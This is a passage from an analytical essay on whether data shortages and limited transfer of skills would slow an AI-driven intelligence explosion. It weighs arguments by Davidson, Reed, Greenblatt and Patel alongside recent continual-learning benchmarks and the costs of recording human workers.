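We can learn little from these experiments about data better than humans can produce, because many of them used questions with known answers or taught small models to do what larger ones already could. Sonnet 5's work on the stronger Opus 4.8 is closer to what recursive self-improvement would require, but it concerned behaviour rather than research ability.

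### A constant handicap and a growing one

Davidson's main argument is that an obstacle can slow every step of progress and still leave each step shorter than the one before. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make everything take 50% longer, the two stages take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

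This works because the data problem delays each step in proportion to the step's length. The table shows what happens with other kinds of delay, starting from four equal improvements that would take 12, 8, 5.3 and 3.6 months without any data problem.

| Data cost | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 |
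| Every step takes 6 months longer | 18 | 14 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| The handicap itself grows by half at every step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

In the last row, the first step takes 1.5 times as long as it would have, the second 2.25 times and the third 3.4 times. This slowdown exactly cancels the acceleration. If it grew any faster, each step would take longer than the last.

Forethought argues that the handicap should stay about the same, because a company above the ceiling can't draw on human data for its next improvement but couldn't for the previous one either. Likewise, every new paradigm arrives without a body of human writing. But a constant handicap could add either the same percentage or the same number of months to each step, and the steps keep shrinking at the original rate only if the percentage is constant.

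The percentage would stay roughly constant if AI did all the data work, because that work would speed up along with the rest of the research. But some of the delay might come from steps that extra AI labour can't speed up, such as a long training run or waiting for a human specialist's answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) studies this kind of limit using "generation time", the time each round of the loop takes. If that time has a minimum, capability can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round adds enough. A fixed delay for building data would therefore encourage a company to make fewer, larger improvements.

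The handicap could also grow. As research becomes more complex, checking a solution might stop being much easier than finding one, so each improvement would take more effort to check than the last. The paradigm tax might grow too, because each new technique makes more of the human record outdated, and after several, most of it is.

But the part of the handicap that comes from outdated human material can't grow forever, because eventually none of that material will be useful. Suppose the handicap grows by half at each of the first three steps and then levels off. The steps would take 18, 18, 18, 12 and 8 months. Progress would seem to have stopped accelerating for four and a half years, and then acceleration would resume. Davidson's conclusion would be right in the long run, but the delay would be much longer than under a constant 50% handicap.

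Progress could instead speed up once data reaches the human level. Improving data may have become gradually harder as it approached that level, in which case past trends already include the slowdown. If the difficulty then stopped growing, progress would speed up more than those trends suggest. Davidson considers this possible but thinks a sudden increase in difficulty is more likely, because constructing data is a different kind of work from extracting it.

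### The returns parameter r

Whether the steps shrink at all depends on a number that forecasters call r, the return to research effort. If research effort doubles, r is the number of times efficiency doubles. In a simple model,

efficiency = (total research effort so far)^r

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency lets twice as many AI researchers run on those chips, but total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double efficiency again. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before.

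If r is exactly 1, this ratio is 1 and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Above 1 the doublings come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down. The steps of 12, 8 and 5.3 months correspond to an r of about 2.4 if each one is a doubling. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for a different quantity, which also has its threshold at 1.)

A constant percentage handicap makes every doubling take longer by the same factor, as having fewer chips would, so it doesn't change r. A handicap that grows with each doubling lowers r, because each further improvement takes more effort than the old trend implied. If the handicap grows by half with each doubling, an r of 2.4 falls to 1.

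| Original r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth in the handicap, per doubling, that ends acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 89% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 26% |
| 2 | 71% | 41% |
| 2.4 | 67% | 50% |

So Davidson's claim is much safer if r is well above 1. If r is 1.2, a data handicap that grows by an eighth per doubling is enough to end the acceleration. Other problems could bring r close to that point first. Forethought says that if algorithmic progress would be only half as fast without larger training runs, r would also be half as high. Davidson accepts that this could well prevent an explosion, but counts it as a shortage of compute. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* roughly estimates that accounting for the compute experiments need cuts the effective return by about two-thirds, to below 1. In that case, progress would not accelerate even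 without data problems.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how a data shortage could directly weaken the loop. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI only in combination with data and training compute. If data is hard to replace and doesn't grow, each gain in efficiency adds less to capability than the last.

The earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5 shows how strong this effect could be, if we count better algorithms as extra compute. At first, 1% more effective compute raises output by 0.9%, but after effective compute has grown ninefold with the same data, another 1% raises output by only 0.5%. If capability responded in the same way, an effective r of 1.5 would fall to about 0.8.

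But data probably won't stay the same, since models can help construct it. The group also describes an economic loop in which more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more data. This loop is slower than a purely digital one because it depends on sales and new suppliers. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, includes data among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. The two don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

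### How to tell a delay from a lasting drag

In the table of step lengths, the first step takes 18 months under every kind of data cost. One slow step after AI matches human researchers would therefore show that there is a data cost, but not which kind. To identify the kind, an outside observer would need to compare at least two or three steps of equal size and correct for any growth in the number of chips.

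A laboratory could find out sooner whether the handicap is growing by tracking data work's share of its own research effort. Transformer reports guesses that generating data takes around 20% of companies' compute. As an illustration, assume that data work starts at a fifth of all research effort and that the handicap consists entirely of extra data work. If the handicap raised total effort by a constant 50%, data's share would rise to about 47% and stay there. If it multiplied total effort by 1.5 again at each step, the share would reach 64% at the second step and 76% at the third. A rising share could also mean that data work had become more rewarding, so the laboratory would have to check how much effort each gain in capability took.

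The paradigm tax is easier to test before AI matches the best researchers. Developers could train a model only on text from before a technique such as mixture of experts became common, then give one copy the original papers, another the papers plus many model-written examples, and a third everything people later wrote about the technique. The difference in how well the copies use the technique in research would measure the tax, and the cost of producing the model-written examples would show how expensive the tax is to offset. Repeating the test with a technique that builds on the first would show whether the tax grows.

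*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also proposes isolating data's contribution to past software gains and giving researchers randomised compute budgets. These experiments would improve estimates of r, which matters at least as much as the size of the data cost.

### The estimate of at most a factor of two

Forethought's Davidson would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling together made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, not a calculation, and it fits a constant handicap much better than a growing one. If the steps in the table continued, the first six would take 1.5 times as long in total with a constant 50% handicap, 2.1 times as long with six extra months per step, and 3.3 times as long with the growing handicap.

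A twofold delay would still leave progress faster than it is today. Davidson estimates that AI might already have increased research labour tenfold when the explosion starts. He attributes about half of research progress to labour and the rest to compute, so software progress would speed up by about the square root of ten, or roughly threefold. If the need for data halved that speed, progress would still be about 1.6 times today's pace, before any further acceleration.

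In the most substantial criticism in the comments under the essay, a reader suggests that AI may be unable to start accelerating its own progress until it learns about as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field and a researcher has only a few examples of what works with a new method.

Forethought had partly anticipated the reader's objection. Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. Without those people, he thinks AI would get by through constant checking and very long thinking, and would make up the lost time with its advantages elsewhere. In experiments by Lim et al. and Kirgis et al., agents ran and repaired their experiments well but rarely found a better direction when the first one failed. If that weakness persists, the objection is stronger than Davidson allows, because extra checking helps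 an agent notice that an idea has failed but not find a better one.

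## Whether gains in AI research carry over to work without data or environments

Even a self-improvement loop that runs at full speed might leave an AI company with a system that trains models better than any person but can't run a factory. Greenblatt expects AI to outperform people at every job within about a year of automating AI research, which depends on ability gained in research spreading to law, politics and chip-making. By the end of the podcast, Patel accepted that the loop would run quickly but still doubted that the ability would spread. Tom Reed, the former GovAI researcher, doubts that the loop would be quick, but his main argument would apply even if it were.

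### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that a data centre of automated researchers wouldn't soon surpass people at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He thinks an isolated AI would keep raising its scores on tests without becoming much more capable outside the laboratory. His argument goes roughly like this:

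1. People and AI systems can acquire most skills only by practising them.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies don't have data that would let a model practise.
3. Better sample efficiency won't solve this, because for most work the data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations won't solve it either, because AI can't judge success at work it doesn't understand, and because people reveal some of their preferences only when they use or buy something.
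5. The data will therefore arrive only as companies put AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

Reed argues that models need practice to gain a skill, and points to how uneven their abilities are. They have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but are far from able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize's account of how one engineer spends a week on an environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model. He suggests that nobody would have to fix failures one by one if skills transferred easily. The evidence on transfer only partly supports him. Practice in one setting sometimes made models worse in others, but Zeng and colleagues found that practice in hundreds of settings helped with new ones.

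The claim about missing data depends on the difference between writing about a task and a record of someone doing it. Reed's example is the card game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write convincingly about the game, but he says Claude doesn't play it very well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also guesses that if the internet had never existed, developing today's coding models would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks most other work is now in the position coding would be in without the internet.

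Code is the main exception to the claim about missing data, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed also exempts some legal, marketing and communications work, which AI companies do for themselves and can observe. These companies can also observe their own AI research, so the claim doesn't apply to much of the self-improvement loop.

### Why simulation might fail

A company that simulates a job still has to know whether its model is getting better at the real one. Reed notes that even in coding, automatic tests pass many changes that a project's maintainers would reject. It would be much harder to test whether a new model had become better at winning the presidency. Patel raised a similar problem on the Dwarkesh podcast when he said OpenAI had to use GPT-4.5, its unusually large model, to see that it wasn't good enough.

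Reed's other objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers' preferences are scattered among millions of people, who often reveal them only by choosing. The data centre lacks this information because it doesn't exist until the product does. Reed has had a similar experience with the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans his strategy for weeks and the other players make it useless within about five minutes of a twelve-hour game.

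Patel argues in the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable, meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it from the same starting point. It is easy to check whether an agent has ordered the right item from Amazon, but Amazon would block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel thinks this is one reason computer use has improved more slowly than coding. Companies can build copies of websites, and AI should get better at building them, but they can't copy an election or a court case.

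Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold a more general version of this view. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep learning. They founded a company to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

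These objections are strongest when success depends on how other people react. They are weaker in a chip factory, where instruments can measure whether a change reduced defects. An inaccurate simulation can also be useful. An invented market can't show what real customers want, but practice in thousands of invented markets might teach a model how to find out.

### From no records to slow learning

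Reed's weakest inference is that AI can't learn a skill quickly if no record of it exists. He is right that even a thousandfold improvement in sample efficiency is useless with no data, but a model would start getting data once it started work. A new employee also arrives with no record of how her company operates, and she learns by asking questions, making mistakes and watching colleagues. Patel mentions a common estimate that employees take six months or more to become worth their cost. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person might need about as long, and its copies could pool what they learned.

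Reed has therefore shown that AI needs contact with the real world, but not that it needs much. The time required depends on how quickly results come back. A skill that takes 20 rounds of trying something, seeing the result and adjusting would take 20 days to learn if each result took a day, and five years if each took three months. A thousand copies of the AI can help by trying different things in the same round, but they can't make the results arrive sooner.

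Reed anticipates this reply and asks how researchers in a data centre could perfect a method for learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. He says evolution had such a set when it produced human intelligence.

### Learning algorithms and trained models

Forethought argues that if AI researchers found a very sample-efficient learning algorithm using only digital tasks, it would probably work on other jobs too. It says people who doubt this confuse a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer was designed for text and later worked for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use that ability to study string theory.

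Forethought also proposes developing the algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then testing it on very different ones, such as a multiplayer game, specialised accounting software or a government's IT system. Researchers would add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the algorithm until it transferred well. This answers Reed's question about where the test problems would come from well, although most of the tests would still give faster and clearer feedback than work in politics or management does.

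However, Forethought's examples only partly support its argument, which needs an algorithm that works in new fields and learns them from little data. AlphaZero and transformers both worked in new fields, but AlphaZero had to play millions of practice games to learn Go, and transformers needed a great deal of data to learn about images. Human learning is the only example with both properties. It proves that such an algorithm is possible, but doesn't show how hard it would be to find.

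Forethought suggests several ways to make AI learn from less data. Researchers could improve training itself, though Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has increased so far. They could also look for an entirely new kind of system, or have models generate extra practice from a small amount of real data. Finally, they could improve in-context learning, in which a model uses what it has read and done during a session while its weights stay fixed. Forethought expects this to require models that store their thoughts in an internal form instead of words.

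### The engineer at the chip factory

Greenblatt's version relies on in-context learning, or something like it. He would train a model in a huge number of environments where it has to work out what is going on, learn quickly from feedback and manage limited resources, and where a mistake can leave it much worse off. A company could then put the model to work as an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and it would learn the job there because it had practised learning unfamiliar things.

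He sees the beginnings of this in software. He estimates that after about an hour, a current model can understand a large codebase as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, but that it then levels off well short of someone with two years' experience. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, might have understood it as well as a person does after one day. These are his impressions, and code is the field where models have had the most practice.

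Patel replied that very intelligent people are often ineffective in fields they don't know. For example, he said, a brilliant graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran over a deal wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate would have to prepare. He thinks most fields are shallow enough for a quick learner to do well after some practice and conversations with experts.

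Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about whether success on tasks lasting days predicts success on tasks lasting years. Greenblatt would test the model on environments held out of training and on real tasks lasting a few days. In his essay, Patel cites a remark by Amodei that models can get worse with contexts longer than those they were trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skill at short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, but admits he may be reading too much into it.

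Learning within a session also requires a lot of memory. According to Patel, the open model Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory per token. He estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens, which would take up roughly 320 gigabytes. Newer designs compress this memory, but Patel thinks a model that learns throughout a career must eventually store its lessons in its weights. One way to do this is to train the model to make the predictions it would have made with the whole session in view.

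In a more speculative method that Patel calls dreaming, the model would build simulations of its own job and practise in them. He mentions EfficientZero, a program that could probably beat a novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours, because it played dozens of imagined games for each step in the real one. If dreaming worked for office jobs, a small amount of real experience could produce many environments, but an office is much harder to simulate correctly than an Atari game.

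### How well current models learn from experience

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested the ability Greenblatt describes. They wrote 20 text games with hidden and sometimes perverse rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch earns a promotion, while hard work achieves nothing. Players tried each game five or ten times and could use what they learned in earlier attempts. The improvement in the table is the average score in late attempts minus the average score in early ones.

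| Player | Average of best scores | Average of all scores | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top human | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 |
| Top five humans | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 |

Leading models improved about as much as the best people, although the top human reached a higher peak. This is good evidence for Greenblatt's view, because the models couldn't have memorised the games' rules. But the agents sometimes stuck with a strategy that partly worked, while people tried more varied ones. Agents also sometimes learned more slowly when characters or layouts changed between attempts but the rules didn't. And unlike a TSMC engineer, players could restart the games and got an automatic score after every attempt.

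Models did less well in settings closer to real work. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared each system's results when it kept its experience with its results when it started every problem afresh:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best system, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, gained about 25% across six fields, including software, sales forecasting and disease outbreaks. In one task, agents answered 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, and the labels and formats changed halfway through. Across the benchmark, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback contradicting them. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

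Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full record of past work beat the special memory systems they tested. Li and colleagues found the same with Kimi K3 but got mixed results with Claude Opus 5. A full record lets the model reconsider an early misunderstanding, which a summary can turn into a fixed rule. But a full record also takes up the most space, so these findings make Patel's memory problem more serious.

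*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers 89 professional roles. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The best system cleared 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. However, a system that learned nothing but had a 75% chance of passing each level would clear about 45% of the levels and complete about 23% of the tasks. The best system's scores therefore show that the work is hard for current agents, but not how much they learn from experience.

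Together, the three benchmarks suggest that models can already learn unfamiliar rules quickly when feedback is fast and clear, but are much less reliable when conditions change. None of the benchmarks tests an agent over months of work, so they can't settle the disagreement about long projects.

### A thousand recorded workers

If learning on the job isn't enough, AI companies could collect the missing records. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would provide about 333 years of experience per occupation.

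The cost looks manageable. At 2,000 working hours a year, the recordings would total about 667,000 hours. At $50 an hour, recording one occupation would cost $33 million, and recording a thousand would cost $33 billion and involve a million people. But the example depends on several assumptions.

One obstacle is access to data. Many companies rely on their data for protection from competitors, and Forethought accepts that refusing to share it is the norm today. It expects AI companies to offer very high prices, or to train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use. Deals could still fail if suppliers hold out for more. In Forethought's example, three suppliers to the sandwich industry each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third supplier takes $4 because it is now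 the scarce one. Each would therefore prefer to be the one that holds out, and the two that sold would have less than before. Staff may also resist training their replacements, and privacy law could cause delays in some industries, though Forethought doubts that the legal barriers are strong.

The recordings also have to be good enough to learn from. A camera shows what an engineer did, but often not why, or what would have happened if she had done something else. Transformer reports that such recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Forethought assumes that the intelligence explosion has already produced a learner as efficient as a person, which could learn from messy data. Even such a learner would learn less from watching other people work for 333 years than from doing the job for that long and seeing the consequences.

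Finally, 333 years of experience collected in four months is different from 333 consecutive years. The table assumes that events happen randomly at the stated average rate.

| Event | Chance that the recordings include at least one |
|---|---|
| Happens to each worker about once in a 40-year career | over 99% |
| Happens once in 1,000 years of work | 28% |
| Hits the whole industry at once, about every ten years | 3% |

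Recording 10,000 workers would raise the second figure to 96% but leave the third at 3%, because all the recordings would cover the same four months. They would also contain only fragments of any two-year project. These gaps matter more for financial regulators, who are most valuable in rare crises, than for consultants. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel doubts that the millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the others had missed.

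Reed concedes in a footnote that an AI company could build factories and have its workers wear cameras, but he says this would be expensive and would still tie progress to the real economy. He told Transformer that even if everyone at TSMC recorded and narrated their work, the first months of data wouldn't be enough, the first attempt to use the data would fail, and such delays could stretch the process by several years. Forethought guesses that AI will learn most of the work at companies facing strong competition within a year after the explosion. Both sides thus expect AI to learn these jobs eventually. Forethought's estimate depends on AI learning fast and on companies handing over their data quickly. The benchmarks make the fast learning more plausible than it would have seemed a few years ago, but they provide no evidence about how quickly companies would hand over their data.

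### If AI is superhuman only at research

Greenblatt thinks that even if political and managerial skills don't transfer, it would be enough for AI to be extremely good at AI research, chip design, building and running chip factories, and designing and operating robots. AI could then build far more computing power and much of the future economy. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships, the telegraph and machine guns, and not needing to be persuasive in Parliament. Patel also noted that robots already work fairly well when people control them remotely, so better control software alone could make them much more useful.

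Reed's point about missing records still applies to the fallback, though his point about hidden preferences doesn't, because a chip either works or fails. Chip-making depends heavily on experience that stays inside a few companies, which is why both sides used TSMC as the example. AI would have to obtain that experience or repeat the experiments that produced it.

Physical experiments also take time. If each test of a new manufacturing process took three months, ten tests that each depended on the last would take two and a half years, however many AIs studied the results. Better simulations could reduce the number of tests, and separate factories could run some of them in parallel. Transformer reports that both sides mostly accept such delays, and gives the extreme example of an anti-ageing drug whose benefits might take 60 years to confirm. An AI-led industrial expansion could therefore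 be very large and still begin much more slowly than progress in software.

The fallback still requires political and managerial skill, because someone has to get permission to build the factories, raise the money and deal with suppliers. But people can do that work, and AI companies already employ some who are good at it.
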